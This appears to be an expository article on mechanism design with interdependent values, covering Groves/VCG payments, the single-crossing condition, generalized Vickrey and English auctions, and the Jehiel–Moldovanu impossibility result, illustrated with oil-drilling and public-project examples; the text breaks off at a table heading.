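# Interdependent values and the Jehiel–Moldovanu impossibility of efficient implementation

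## What interdependent values are and why the usual payment rule fails

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set the rules for collective decisions when participants have private information. For example, a government selling a drilling licence wants it to go to the company that would get the most value from it. Only the companies know what the licence is worth to them, and a company that expects to pay according to what it reports has a reason to lie. The government can address this by tying payments to the companies' reports so that each company earns the most by reporting honestly.

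Economists have known since the early 1970s how to set payments that lead self-interested parties to reveal their information and reach the best outcome when values are private. Values are private when nothing one party knows would change what an outcome is worth to another. They are interdependent when what an outcome is worth to one party depends on information that only another party holds. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) proved in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* that if values are interdependent, and each party's information is independent of the others' and has more than one dimension, then no such payments exist outside a few special cases.

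### The model

A designer must choose one alternative from a list, and the choice matters to n agents, who may be people, firms or governments. When a single object is for sale, the alternatives are "agent 1 gets it", "agent 2 gets it" and so on, and "the seller keeps it". When several objects are for sale, each alternative is a complete division of the objects among the parties.

Each agent i privately observes a signal s_i, which economists also call its type. A signal may be one number, such as an estimate of the oil under a field, or several numbers, such as that estimate together with a drilling cost. The valuation v_i is what an alternative k is worth to agent i in money, and it is a function of everyone's signals. If agent i also receives a payment x_i (a negative number when the agent pays), its utility is

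v_i(k, s_1, ..., s_n) + x_i

Utility is quasilinear, meaning that it equals an agent's valuation plus any money received. A dollar is therefore worth the same to every agent, so the designer can add valuations across agents. An alternative is efficient if it maximizes the sum of valuations given all the signals. The sum excludes payments because they only move money among the agents and the designer.

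When one object is for sale and only its owner gets anything from it, v_i(s_1, ..., s_n) can stand for buyer i's value of owning it, and efficiency means that the object goes to whoever values it most. Dasgupta and Maskin (2000), in *Efficient Auctions*, call an auction efficient only if this happens for every possible combination of signals, with each buyer's valuation calculated from all the signals. In their basic set-up, everybody knows the functions v_1, ..., v_n, and only the signals are private. They regard common knowledge of the functions as a strong assumption, and they look for auction rules that work even if the seller doesn't know them.

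In *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (1999), the working-paper version of their theorem, Jehiel and Moldovanu require only efficiency. They do not require payments to sum to zero or agents to be willing to participate, which makes the impossibility result stronger.

### One oil tract, three sets of assumptions

Suppose that two companies want the right to drill on a tract of land. All figures are in millions of dollars.

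If a public survey has already measured the oil in a tract, and each firm privately knows its own cost of extraction, the firms have private values. Firm 1's profit depends on its own cost and on nothing that only firm 2 knows, so v_1 = s_1, and likewise v_2 = s_2. Firm 1 might like to know firm 2's cost in order to guess how firm 2 will bid, but this would not change what the tract is worth to firm 1. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, thought the private-values assumption was most nearly true of nondurable consumer goods. It is less accurate for a painting, whose buyer may resell it, enjoy other people's admiration of it, or doubt that it is genuine.

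Suppose instead that there is no public survey and the two companies have identical costs. Firm 1 has drilled a test well in the northern half of the tract and firm 2 in the southern half, and the tract is worth v_1 = v_2 = s_1 + s_2 to either of them. This is a common value, the special case of interdependent values in which the object is worth the same to everyone. Bidding is hard because the company with the more optimistic estimate tends to win and then find that it has paid too much. Efficiency is trivial, though, because, as Dasgupta and Maskin point out, giving the object to one buyer is as good as giving it to any other.

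The case that matters for the theory lies between these two. Let each company extract oil most cheaply from the half that it tested, because its existing wells and pipes stand next to that half. Then, for instance, v_1 = s_1 + ½ s_2 and v_2 = s_2 + ½ s_1. It now matters who gets the tract, and neither company can work out its own value by itself. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2020), which explains the prize for Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson's work on auctions, most auctions in the real world mix private and common components in this way. (Readers who go to the literature should know that Dasgupta and Maskin use "common values" for every kind of interdependence. Here the phrase keeps its narrow sense.)

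### Caring what others know and caring what others get

Economists also call interdependent values informational externalities. An allocative externality instead arises when an agent is affected by who else receives an object. For example, a mobile operator may know for certain that it will lose 30 million if a newcomer wins a licence and 5 million if an established rival does. The operator cares who wins, but its values are private because nobody else's information would change its estimate of either loss.

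Both effects are often present. Jehiel and Moldovanu give the example of competing firms that seek a licence to use a new, cost-cutting invention. A firm's profit depends on which rivals also hold a licence and on the rivals' costs, which the rivals know better than the firm does. In a later survey, *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (2005), they find the same mixture in the European sales of third-generation mobile licences. They distinguish the two effects because the usual payment rule can handle allocative externalities but fails when there are informational ones.

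### Beliefs, reports and honesty

Signals are independent if an agent can learn nothing about the others' signals from its own; otherwise they are correlated. Correlation concerns what agents believe, while interdependence concerns what they stand to gain, and either can occur without the other. If the geology of the northern half is unrelated to that of the southern half, the two test wells give independent signals even though each result matters to both companies. If both companies test the same reservoir, and each result equals the true quantity plus an error, then a high reading for one company makes a high reading for the other more likely. Jehiel and Moldovanu call independence "the most seriously restrictive assumption" of their model, and the impossibility result depends heavily on it.

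A mechanism is any set of rules that turns what the agents do into an alternative and a set of payments. In the simplest kind, a direct mechanism, each agent reports a signal and the designer applies rules announced beforehand. The revelation principle is the theorem that every equilibrium of every mechanism is equivalent to an equilibrium of some direct mechanism in which everyone reports truthfully. So if no direct mechanism has a truthful equilibrium that always reaches the efficient outcome, no auction format or bargaining procedure has an equilibrium that does.

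A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if truthful reporting is each agent's best choice on average, given its beliefs about the others' signals and assuming they report truthfully. The stronger condition of ex post incentive compatibility requires truthful reporting to be each agent's best choice whatever the others' signals are, again assuming they report truthfully. An agent would then not regret its honesty even after seeing the others' signals, so its beliefs about them do not matter.

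Under private values the designer can even hope to make truth-telling a dominant strategy, meaning that it is each firm's best choice even if the others lie. With interdependent values this is usually not possible. In the mixed case above, where v_1 = s_1 + ½ s_2, if firm 2 reports a signal of 16 when its true signal is 8, the designer overestimates the tract's value to firm 1 by 4 million. Firm 1 may then report honestly and win the tract at a price higher than the tract is worth to it.

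### The Groves payment under private values

*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) studies a conglomerate whose head wants accurate information from the managers of semi-independent units. Economists often call Groves's payment rule the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, because Vickrey and Clarke also arrived at versions of it. The designer picks the alternative with the largest sum of reported valuations. Each agent then receives the sum of the others' reported valuations for that alternative, less a charge that its own report cannot affect.

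In the surveyed tract example, v_1 = s_1 = 10 and v_2 = s_2 = 8. Let firm 1's charge be 8, which is what firm 2 would have gained from the tract if firm 1 had not been there. If firm 1 reports 10, the designer gives it the tract and firm 2 gains nothing. Firm 1 then receives 0 − 8 = −8, so it pays 8 for something worth 10 and gains 2. Any other report above 8 has the same result. If firm 1 reports less than 8, firm 2 gets the tract, and firm 1 receives 8 − 8 = 0 and gains nothing. If firm 1's true value were 6, an honest report would leave it with nothing, while an inflated report of 9 would win it the tract at a price of 8, for a loss of 2. With one object, the Groves payment therefore reproduces the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

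The reason goes beyond auctions. Under the Groves payment agent i ends up with

v_i(k, s_i) + (the others' reported valuations of k) − (a charge it cannot affect)

Apart from the charge, the agent's payoff is the sum of everyone's valuations, including the agent's own true valuation. The designer picks k to maximize the same sum, but with the agent's reported valuation in place of the true one. If the agent reports truthfully, the designer therefore maximizes exactly what the agent wants maximized. The argument doesn't depend on whether signals are single numbers, how they are distributed, or whether agents care who gets what, so Jehiel and Moldovanu can state the result for private values in full generality.

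### The same payment when one firm's value depends on the other's signal

The only change is that firm 1's signal now comes from a test well, and good results there also raise the tract's value to firm 2, by half as much. So v_1 = s_1 as before, while v_2 = s_2 + ½ s_1. The true signals are still 10 and 8, so the tract is worth 10 to firm 1 and 13 to firm 2, and firm 2 should have it. The Groves payment still applies, and firm 1's charge is still firm 2's reported signal, 8, which firm 1 cannot influence. Firm 2 reports honestly. The table gives firm 1's results for three reports.

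| Firm 1's report | Values the designer compares (firm 1, firm 2) | Who gets the tract | Firm 1's payment | Firm 1's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (honest) | 10, 13 | Firm 2 | +5 | 5 |
| 14 | 14, 15 | Firm 2 | +7 | 7 |
| 20 | 20, 18 | Firm 1 | −8 | 2 |

By reporting 14 instead of 10, firm 1 raises the tract's apparent value to firm 2 and collects the difference. Firm 2 still has the same tract with the same oil, worth 13 to it. Reporting 20 would be too high, because firm 1 would then win the tract and forgo the payment.

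Firm 1 does not know firm 2's signal, so it has to choose the report with the highest average payoff. Suppose it considers every value of s_2 from 0 to 20 equally likely. If it reports r, it wins whenever s_2 is below r/2, gaining 10 − s_2, and otherwise it receives r/2. An honest report of 10 wins a quarter of the time, with an average gain of 7.5, and brings in 5 the rest of the time, for an average of about 5.6. The average is highest, at 7.5, when firm 1 reports 20, double its true signal. With that report, firm 1 gets the tract whenever s_2 is between 5 and 10, as it is here, even though the tract is worth more to firm 2.

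The incentive to exaggerate depends little on the size of the numbers. A small exaggeration by firm 1 may shift the tract to the wrong firm, but only when the two values are almost equal, so the loss is negligible. It also raises the payment firm 1 receives by half a dollar for every dollar of exaggeration whenever firm 2 wins, which happens three-quarters of the time. The gain is therefore larger than the loss for any small enough lie. The same reasoning applies whenever an agent's signal raises the others' valuations. If the signal lowers them, the profitable lie is an understatement.

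The usual payment rule fails because the designer computes firm 1's payment from firm 2's valuation at the signal firm 1 reported, while firm 2's real profit depends on the signal firm 1 actually holds. This problem does not arise under private values, because firm 2's valuation does not depend on firm 1's signal. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, observed that earlier impossibility results assumed that agents cannot observe their gains from the decision, and he showed that efficiency can be restored if the final payments wait until agents have observed those gains.

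Charging the winner the tract's value to the loser, calculated from the reported signals, rewards the opposite lie, underreporting, because the winner's own report affects the price. Suppose firm 1's true signal is 20 and firm 2's is 8, so the tract is worth 20 to firm 1 and 18 to firm 2. If both firms report honestly, firm 1 wins, pays 18 and gains 2. If firm 1 reports 17 instead, firm 2's value appears to be only 16.5, so firm 1 still wins, pays 16.5 and gains 3.5.

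An ordinary sealed-bid second-price auction, in which buyers don't report their signals, fails for a different reason, which Dasgupta and Maskin show with a three-buyer example. The valuations are v_1 = s_1 + ½ s_2 + ¼ s_3, v_2 = s_2 + ¼ s_1 + ½ s_3 and v_3 = s_3. When s_1 and s_2 both equal 1, buyer 1 should win if s_3 is slightly below 1, and buyer 2 should win if it is slightly above. But buyers 1 and 2 each know only their own signal when they bid, so which of them bids higher cannot depend on s_3.

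None of this proves that every payment rule must fail. In the two-firm example, firm 1 holds a single number that affects its own value more than firm 2's, and Dasgupta and Maskin found a payment that works in that situation. Such repairs may be more fragile than the original. Chung and Ely (2019) note that nobody had shown the extensions of VCG to interdependent values to be as robust as VCG is under private values. The open question is when another payment rule can make honesty worthwhile where the Groves payment does not, and what the designer must know or wait for to use it.

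## One-dimensional signals: the single-crossing condition and the generalized Vickrey auction

If each party's private information is a single number, a different payment rule can give parties an incentive to report honestly and allocate the object to whoever values it most. The main requirement is that a party's signal affects its own value more than its rivals' values. Eric Maskin showed in 1992 that this condition is enough to make an ascending auction with two bidders efficient. Dasgupta and Maskin later found a sealed-bid auction that works for any number of buyers and objects.

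### The single-crossing condition

Dasgupta and Maskin assume that a higher signal always raises a buyer's own value. Their further condition applies wherever two buyers, i and j, tie for the highest value:

∂v_i/∂s_i > ∂v_j/∂s_i whenever v_i = v_j = the highest value of all

The left side is the rate at which buyer i's value rises with its own signal, and the right side is the rate at which buyer j's value rises with that same signal. If the two values are tied, a slightly higher signal for buyer i therefore puts buyer i ahead. With two buyers, v_i can overtake v_j as s_i rises but can never fall behind again, so the two curves cross at most once.

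In the example where v_1 = s_1 + ½ s_2 and v_2 = s_2 + ½ s_1, the condition holds because 1 is greater than ½. It also holds where v_1 = s_1 and v_2 = s_2 + ½ s_1, the case in which firm 1 gained by exaggerating under the Groves payment. With private values the right side is zero, so the condition holds. With a pure common value the two sides are equal and the condition fails, but the allocation is efficient whoever wins.

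Dasgupta and Maskin also give a reason to expect the condition when signals are noisy estimates. Suppose each buyer's true value is the sum of a part common to all buyers and a part specific to that buyer, and each buyer observes its own value with error. A higher signal then raises the estimate of both parts of the buyer's own value, but only of the common part of a rival's.

### Two drillers who cannot both be honest and efficient

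The condition can easily fail when costs differ. In Dasgupta and Maskin's example, two drillers compete for a tract, and oil sells at 4 per unit. Driller 1 has a fixed cost of 1 and pays 2 for each unit it extracts. Driller 2 has a fixed cost of 2 but pays only 1 per unit. Driller 1 alone has tested the tract and knows the expected quantity, s. Therefore

v_1 = (4 − 2)s − 1 = 2s − 1
v_2 = (4 − 1)s − 2 = 3s − 2

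Nobody should drill if s is below ½. Driller 1 should have the tract if s is between ½ and 1, and driller 2 should have it if s is above 1. The two values are equal at s = 1, where driller 1's signal raises driller 1's value at a rate of 2 and driller 2's value at a rate of 3, which violates the single-crossing condition.

Let R(s) be the payment that driller 1 receives for reporting s. Take a large quantity s, above 1, and a small quantity s′, between ½ and 1. If the true quantity is s, driller 1 must prefer giving up the tract to claiming that the quantity is only s′:

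R(s) ≥ 2s − 1 + R(s′)

If the true quantity is s′, driller 1 must prefer keeping the tract to claiming that the quantity is s:

2s′ − 1 + R(s′) ≥ R(s)

Together these inequalities imply 2s′ ≥ 2s, which is impossible because s′ is smaller than s. The conflict arises because driller 1 values the tract more when there is more oil, but efficiency requires that it get the tract only when there is less. For instance, if s is 2, driller 1 must be paid at least 3 more for giving up the tract than for getting it. But with that difference in payment, driller 1 will also give up the tract when the quantity is 0.75 and the tract is worth only 0.5 to it.

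The argument assumes that only the winning driller can measure the oil afterwards. It also depends on what driller 1's signal reveals about other people's information. Dasgupta and Maskin claim that whenever single crossing fails, there is some distribution of independent signals under which no auction is efficient. If the signals were correlated, the seller could build an efficient auction without single crossing by using a method that Crémer and McLean published in 1988. So single crossing is necessary only if the auction must be efficient for every distribution of signals.

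### The generalized Vickrey auction

Chung and Ely (2019), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, describe the direct form of the auction, in which buyers report their signals. The auctioneer calculates each buyer's value from the reports and gives the object to the buyer with the highest value. The winner pays its own value, recalculated at the lowest signal that would still have won.

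Suppose again that v_1 = s_1 + ½ s_2 and v_2 = s_2 + ½ s_1, and that the signals are 0.8 and 0.6, in millions of dollars. The tract is worth 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 to firm 1 and 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 to firm 2, so firm 1 wins. Firm 1 would still have won with any signal above 0.6. With a signal of 0.6, its value would have been 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, so it pays 0.9 and gains 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2.

Neither firm can gain by lying. Firm 1 wins at the same price with any report above 0.6, because the price depends only on firm 2's report. If it reports less than 0.6, it loses the tract and gains nothing. Firm 2 loses and earns zero if it reports honestly. To win, it would have to report more than 0.8, and it would then pay its value at a signal of 0.8, which is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, for a tract worth 1.0 to it.

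The price of 0.9 is also firm 2's value at the point where the firms tie. If firm 1 instead paid 1.0, the tract's actual value to firm 2, it would again have an incentive to underreport.

The same argument works for any valuations that satisfy the condition. If s_i* is the lowest signal with which buyer i wins, its gain from winning is its value at s_i minus its value at s_i*, which is positive exactly when s_i is above s_i*. Under single crossing, buyer i also has the highest value exactly when s_i is above s_i*, so it wants to win exactly when it should. In the drillers' case there is no such threshold, because driller 1 should win at intermediate signals and lose at high ones.

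The argument does not depend on probabilities, so honest reporting is ex post incentive compatible for any joint distribution of the signals, even if they are correlated. It is still not a dominant strategy, because a rival's false report can make an honest winner overpay.

### Bids that depend on the other buyers' values

The direct form works only if the auctioneer knows the functions v_1 and v_2, and even what kind of signal each firm has. Dasgupta and Maskin avoid this requirement, following the Wilson doctrine (named after Robert Wilson) that an auction's rules should not depend on the details of a particular sale.

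In their auction, each firm submits a schedule instead of a signal. Firm 1's schedule, b_1(v_2), is a list of what it would bid for each possible value that the tract might have to firm 2. Firm 1 doesn't know its own value, but it does know how its value goes together with firm 2's. Since v_2 = s_2 + ½ s_1, firm 1 can infer that s_2 = v_2 − ½ s_1. Substituting this into v_1 = s_1 + ½ s_2 gives its honest schedule,

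b_1(v_2) = ¾ s_1 + ½ v_2

which is 0.6 + ½ v_2 when s_1 = 0.8. By the same reasoning, firm 2's honest schedule is b_2(v_1) = 0.45 + ½ v_1 when s_2 = 0.6.

The auctioneer then looks for a fixed point, meaning a pair of values that fits both schedules at once:

v_1 = 0.6 + ½ v_2 and v_2 = 0.45 + ½ v_1

The solution is v_1 = 1.1 and v_2 = 1.0. These are the true values, and the auctioneer has found them without seeing a signal or a valuation function. Firm 1 wins. Its price is the flat bid with which it would have tied, which solves v = 0.45 + ½ v. This gives 0.9, as before.

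With two buyers, the rules require a bid to change by less than a dollar for each dollar of change in the rival's value, so there is at most one fixed point. If there is none, the seller keeps the object. With three or more buyers there may be several fixed points, so Dasgupta and Maskin add a second stage in which the buyers see each other's schedules and choose among the fixed points.

The auction shifts the need for knowledge from the auctioneer to the buyers, but they need to know less about each other than the schedules suggest. With two buyers, only one point on each schedule has to be right, the point where the buyer's bid equals its rival's value. This is 1.2 for firm 1 and 0.9 for firm 2. A firm might know this number from experience, if it has noticed that it tends to value tracts more than its rival does up to a certain price and less above it. A firm that knows nothing about its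 rival can submit a flat schedule, which works much like a bid in an ordinary second-price auction. But the outcome is certain to be efficient only if both firms can work out the points where their values are equal, and each knows that the other can.

Two firms with these valuations don't need schedules. If firm 1 bids 1.2 and firm 2 bids 0.9 in an ordinary second-price auction, firm 1 wins and pays 0.9. Dasgupta and Maskin note that Maskin had already shown that the second-price auction is efficient with two buyers under single crossing.

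Schedules become necessary with three. In the example from the previous section, v_1 = s_1 + ½ s_2 + ¼ s_3, v_2 = s_2 + ¼ s_1 + ½ s_3 and v_3 = s_3. Single crossing holds, because each buyer's signal has a weight of 1 in its own value and at most ½ in anyone else's. The second-price auction fails all the same, because a single bid cannot depend on s_3. The honest schedules are

b_1(v_2, v_3) = ⅞ s_1 + ½ v_2
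b_2(v_1, v_3) = ⅞ s_2 + ¼ v_1 + 7/16 v_3
b_3(v_1, v_2) = s_3

Suppose that s_1 and s_2 are both 1 and s_3 is 0.4. The values at the fixed point are 1.6, 1.45 and 0.4, so buyer 1 wins. It pays 1.4, which is what its value would be if its own signal were 0.8, the signal at which it would tie with buyer 2. If s_3 is 1.6 instead, the values are 1.9, 2.05 and 1.6, and buyer 2 wins. With s_1 and s_2 still at 1, buyer 1's gain from winning is (1 − s_3)/3. This is positive exactly when s_3 is below 1, which is also when buyer 1 should have the object.

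A weakness of this version is that buyer 3, which cannot win in either case, has no incentive either to lie about s_3 or to report it truthfully. Dasgupta and Maskin could give it a positive incentive to be truthful only by making the rules more complicated.

### Choices with more than two outcomes

A sale is a narrow kind of decision, because each buyer either gets the object or doesn't. Jehiel and Moldovanu extend the result to a choice among any number of alternatives, which may also affect agents who receive nothing. Values in their model are weighted sums of the signals. For each alternative k, let a_k be the effect of one more unit of agent i's signal on agent i's own value of k, and let A_k be its effect on the sum of everyone's values of k. They require, for every agent and every pair of alternatives k and m, that

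if a_k > a_m, then A_k > A_m

Ranking the alternatives by how much the agent's signal affects the agent's own value must give the same order as ranking them by how much it affects total welfare. Birulin and Izmalkov (2009), in *On Efficiency of the English Auction*, note that this reduces to the single-crossing condition when nobody cares what others receive. The two drillers violate this condition because driller 1's signal affects driller 1's own value most when driller 1 drills, but affects total welfare most when driller 2 drills.

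When the condition holds, the efficient alternative moves up this common ranking as agent i's signal rises with the other signals fixed. At each threshold signal where the efficient alternative changes, agent i's payment changes by the difference between the old and new alternatives' total value to the other agents, calculated at that signal.

For example, suppose two towns are choosing between no bridge, a one-lane bridge and a two-lane bridge, and only town 1 has measured the traffic, s. One lane is worth 2s to town 1 and two lanes are worth 3s. Town 2 would gain s from one lane and 2s from two lanes, but it would also pay for construction, which costs 3 for one lane and 7 for two. The total value is 0 without a bridge, 3s − 3 with one lane and 5s − 7 with two. One lane is therefore efficient when s is between 1 and 2, and two lanes when s is above 2.

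At s = 1, the one-lane bridge is worth 1 − 3 = −2 to town 2, so town 1 pays 2 for it. At s = 2, town 2 values one lane at −1 and two lanes at −3, so town 1 pays another 2 for the second lane. After payments, town 1's payoff is 0 without a bridge, 2s − 2 with one lane and 3s − 4 with two. If s is 1.5, reporting honestly gives town 1 a payoff of 1, while claiming heavy traffic would give it 0.5 and claiming very light traffic would give it 0. Town 1 prefers one lane to none exactly when s is above 1, and two lanes to one exactly when s is above 2, so it prefers the efficient choice.

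The payments do not depend on how the signals are distributed, and the signals need not be independent. Small changes in the weights preserve the ranking that the condition requires. When a signal has several dimensions, Jehiel and Moldovanu's condition requires an equality instead of a ranking, and almost any change in the weights breaks it.

### When an English auction is enough

Most sellers would rather not collect schedules, and an English auction does not require them. The price rises and bidders drop out until one remains. In the standard model, from Milgrom and Weber, everyone sees who drops out and at what price, and nobody can return. The auctioneer does not need to know anything about values, and a bidder only has to decide at each moment whether to stay.

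With two bidders, single crossing is enough. Firm 2, whose signal is 0.6, stays in until the price at which it would break even if firm 1 dropped out at the same moment. In that case firm 1's signal would also be 0.6 and the tract would be worth 0.9 to firm 2, so firm 2 leaves at 0.9. Firm 1 would have stayed until 1.2, so it wins and pays 0.9.

In the three-buyer example, the English auction has an advantage over the sealed second-price auction because buyer 3 drops out when the price reaches s_3, which reveals s_3 to the other two. If s_3 is 0.4 and the other signals are 1, buyer 2 leaves at 1.4 and buyer 1 wins at that price, the same as in the generalized Vickrey auction. Buyer 3 also has a better reason to reveal its signal, since it would risk overpaying if it stayed too long.

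But single crossing is not always enough with three bidders. Birulin and Izmalkov give a counterexample from Perry and Reny, in which v_1 = s_1 + s_2·s_3, v_2 = ½ s_1 + s_2 and v_3 = s_3. When the signals are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.75, all three values equal 0.75. A small rise in s_2 raises v_1 by 0.75 times as much and v_2 by the full amount, and a small rise in s_3 raises v_1 by 0.6 times as much and v_3 by the full amount, so each signal on its own satisfies the condition. But if s_2 and s_3 rise together by the same small amount, v_1 rises by 1.35 times that amount, and bidder 1's value becomes the highest.

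This makes the English auction fail, because bidders must draw conclusions from the fact that others are still bidding. As the price rises past 0.75 with all three bidders still active, their values can keep pace with the price only if s_2 and s_3 rise and s_1 falls by about 0.56 for each unit of price. Bidder 1 would then have to stay in longer with a lower signal than with a higher one, which no sensible rule for dropping out would require.

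Krishna, in *Asymmetric English Auctions* (2003), gave two conditions, each sufficient for the English auction to be efficient with any number of bidders. As Birulin and Izmalkov explain them, "average crossing" requires that when bidders tie and one bidder's signal rises, each of the others' values rises by less than the average. "Cyclical crossing" requires that a signal have its largest effect on the bidder's own value and that the effect decline in a fixed circular order among the others. Birulin and Izmalkov then found a condition that is essentially necessary and sufficient. If the signals of any group of the bidders tied for the highest value rise slightly, at least one member of that group must still be among those with the highest value. With two bidders this is the ordinary single-crossing condition. When the general condition fails, the English auction has no efficient equilibrium,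 whatever the distribution of signals, except in three special cases.

The generalized Vickrey auction needs only the ordinary single-crossing condition, so it works in Perry and Reny's example where the English auction does not. But it is more complex, which may matter to real bidders. Birulin and Izmalkov cite a laboratory experiment by Kirchkamp and Moldovanu (2004), who compared an English auction with a sealed second-price auction when values were interdependent and asymmetric. The English auction was significantly more efficient, though not every subject followed the equilibrium strategy.

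### Equilibria that nobody wants

Honesty is an equilibrium, but bidders may not settle on it. Chung and Ely show that even with two bidders and single crossing, the second-price auction has infinitely many other ex post equilibria, and that these can give the object to the buyer who values it less.

Their construction applies easily to the two firms. Normally each firm bids 1.5 times its signal. Suppose instead that firm 1 bids aggressively, 0.7 + ½ s_1, when its own signal is between 0.5 and 0.7, and firm 2 bids timidly, 0.5 + ½ s_2, when its own signal is in that range. If the signals are 0.55 and 0.65, firm 1 bids 0.975 and firm 2 bids 0.825. Firm 1 wins, although the tract is worth 0.875 to it and 0.925 to firm 2. Firm 1 pays 0.825 and gains 0.05. Firm 2 would have to pay 0.975 to win, which is more than the tract is worth to it. Neither firm would change its bid even if it knew the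 other's signal.

The second-price auction also has bad equilibria with private values, but they require somebody to use a dominated strategy, meaning one that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. Here, if the interval of signals is narrow enough, bad equilibria exist in which nobody uses a dominated strategy. Chung and Ely therefore eliminate dominated strategies repeatedly. Suppose that signals lie between 0 and 1, and consider a bid of 0.9, which is right for a signal of 0.6. The other firm's signal can add at most 0.5 to a firm's value, so a firm with a signal below 0.4 should never bid 0.9. A firm with a signal above 0.9 should never bid so little. A rival who bids 0.9 must therefore have a signal between 0.4 and 0.9, which means that only firms with signals between 0.45 and 0.7 should bid 0.9. The next round narrows the range to between 0.55 and 0.675, and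 further rounds converge on 0.6.

With two bidders, single crossing is always enough for this process to leave only the efficient equilibrium, but with more bidders the condition must be stronger. Suppose there are n bidders, and each value is a times the bidder's own signal plus the sum of the others' signals. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium of the generalized Vickrey auction whenever a is at least 1. With three or more bidders, however, repeated elimination leads to it only if a is greater than n − 1, so that a bidder's own signal outweighs all the others' together. If a third firm joined the two in the tract example and every rival's signal had a weight of ½, the condition would just fail. Chung and Ely leave open whether some indirect auction could do better, because the revelation principle does not hold for this kind of solution.

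### Why bidders collect the wrong amount of information

So far the firms have had their signals from the start. In reality they choose whether to drill a test well, and an auction that allocates the tract efficiently can still give them the wrong incentive to do so.

Suppose that firm 2 has already drilled its well and firm 1 is deciding whether to drill one. Their signals are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 million dollars. Firm 1 wins the generalized Vickrey auction when its signal is higher than firm 2's. It then receives a value of s_1 + ½ s_2 and pays 1.5 s_2, so it gains s_1 − s_2. If firm 1 drills, its gain averages 1/6 of a million dollars. If it doesn't, it reports the average signal, half a million dollars, and its gain averages 1/8 of a million. Drilling is worth the difference to firm 1, which is 1/24 of a million, or about $42,000.

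The test is worth only half as much to society as to firm 1. Giving the tract to firm 1 instead of firm 2 raises total value by v_1 − v_2, which is ½(s_1 − s_2). Good news from the test well also makes the tract more valuable to firm 2, but the price firm 1 pays does not reflect this, because the auctioneer calculates it at firm 1's lowest winning signal. If the well costs $30,000, firm 1 will drill it, although the information improves the allocation by only about $21,000.

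With private values, the test is worth the same to firm 1 as to society, so firm 1 tests when it should. If one firm's good news is bad news for the other, firm 1 has too little incentive to test, rather than too much. Let v_1 = s_1 − ½ s_2 and v_2 = s_2 − ½ s_1, perhaps because a signal indicates a grade of oil that suits one firm's refinery and not the other's. The test is still worth about $42,000 to firm 1 but is now worth $62,500 to society, so firm 1 will not drill a test well that costs $50,000, even though it should.

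A different auction format would not remove the problem if it were still efficient and ex post incentive compatible. Chung and Ely point out that, in the symmetric linear setting, every direct mechanism with an efficient ex post equilibrium is a generalized Vickrey auction, apart from an extra charge or subsidy that the bidder's own report cannot affect. This charge or subsidy is the same whether or not firm 1 drills, so it does not change firm 1's incentive to drill.

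## The Jehiel–Moldovanu theorem: why efficiency fails when signals have several dimensions

When an agent's signal is a single number, the payments in the previous section make the agent want to switch alternatives at the same thresholds as the efficient decision. If the signal consists of two numbers, these thresholds become curves. Payments can shift the curve along which the agent wants to switch, but they usually cannot give it the same shape as the curve along which the efficient decision switches.

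Eric Maskin found a version of this problem in 1992, for the sale of a single object. Jehiel and Moldovanu then showed how general it is.

### A signal with a private part and a common part

Dasgupta and Maskin illustrate Maskin's point with two drillers who compete for a tract of land. Oil sells at 1 per unit. Driller 1 privately knows its cost of drilling, c_1, and has privately estimated the oil in the eastern half of the tract, e_1. Driller 2 knows its own cost, c_2, and has an estimate for the western half, e_2. The tract is therefore worth

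v_1 = e_1 + e_2 − c_1
v_2 = e_1 + e_2 − c_2

Each driller's cost is the private part of its signal, and its estimate is the common part. Since both drillers would extract the same oil, efficiency requires that the one with the lower cost get the tract.

Now let t_1 = e_1 − c_1 and t_2 = e_2 − c_2. Anyone who knows t_1 and e_1 also knows c_1, so the pair (t_1, e_1) contains the same information as driller 1's original signal. With these variables the values become

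v_1 = t_1 + e_2
v_2 = t_2 + e_1

The estimate e_1 no longer appears in v_1. For a given t_1, driller 1 does not care whether it has a lot of oil and a high cost or little oil and a low cost. But driller 2 cares about e_1, so the efficient decision depends on e_1.

Suppose driller 2's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Driller 1 should win 90% of the time if its estimate is 1.2 and its cost is 0.2, but only 60% of the time if its estimate is 1.8 and its cost is 0.8. In both cases t_1 is 1, and the tract is worth 1 + e_2 to driller 1. Any given bid therefore earns driller 1 the same profit in either case, so it has no reason to bid differently.

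The auctioneer can give driller 1 a reason not to lie about e_1 at isolated values of t_1, but not at all of them. For example, it could offer driller 1 a choice between a 90% chance of winning and a 60% chance, with a price difference that makes the two offers equally good when t_1 is exactly 1. Driller 1 then loses nothing by letting its choice reveal e_1 honestly. But if t_1 is slightly higher, driller 1 strictly prefers the 90% chance whatever its own cost, and if t_1 is slightly lower, it strictly prefers the 60% chance. Dasgupta and Maskin avoid the complication of ties by considering only equilibria in which a buyer behaves the same way whenever it faces the same decision, a restriction that Jehiel and Moldovanu do not need.

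Jehiel and Moldovanu prove a general version of the result. Suppose that one part of an agent's signal affects only another agent's value of an alternative, and another part affects the agent's own value of it. If the efficient decision depends on the first part, no efficient mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible. The proof requires the agent to have a stake in the alternative, because an expert whose payoff doesn't depend on what it knows has no reason to lie.

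If a driller's estimate counts fully toward its own value but only by a factor b toward its rival's, efficiency is impossible for any positive b, however small. But the efficiency loss shrinks with b, because an auctioneer who gives the tract to the driller with the higher t makes a mistake only when t_1 and t_2 differ by less than b times the difference between the two estimates.

In a later version of their paper, Jehiel and Moldovanu explain the difficulty by counting the payments the designer can vary. The designer has only one for the alternative in which driller 1 wins, and one payment cannot get driller 1 to reveal two numbers.

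### One number and one payment for each alternative

Jehiel and Moldovanu's main theorem shows that the problem remains even if an agent has only one number about each alternative, although this counting argument suggests that it should go away.

Suppose that two towns must choose between a road and a library. Town 1 has surveyed its residents and privately knows that the road is worth s_A to it and the library s_B. The road is worth half as much to town 2, s_A/2. The library is worth h to town 2, regardless of s_B.

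| | Road | Library |
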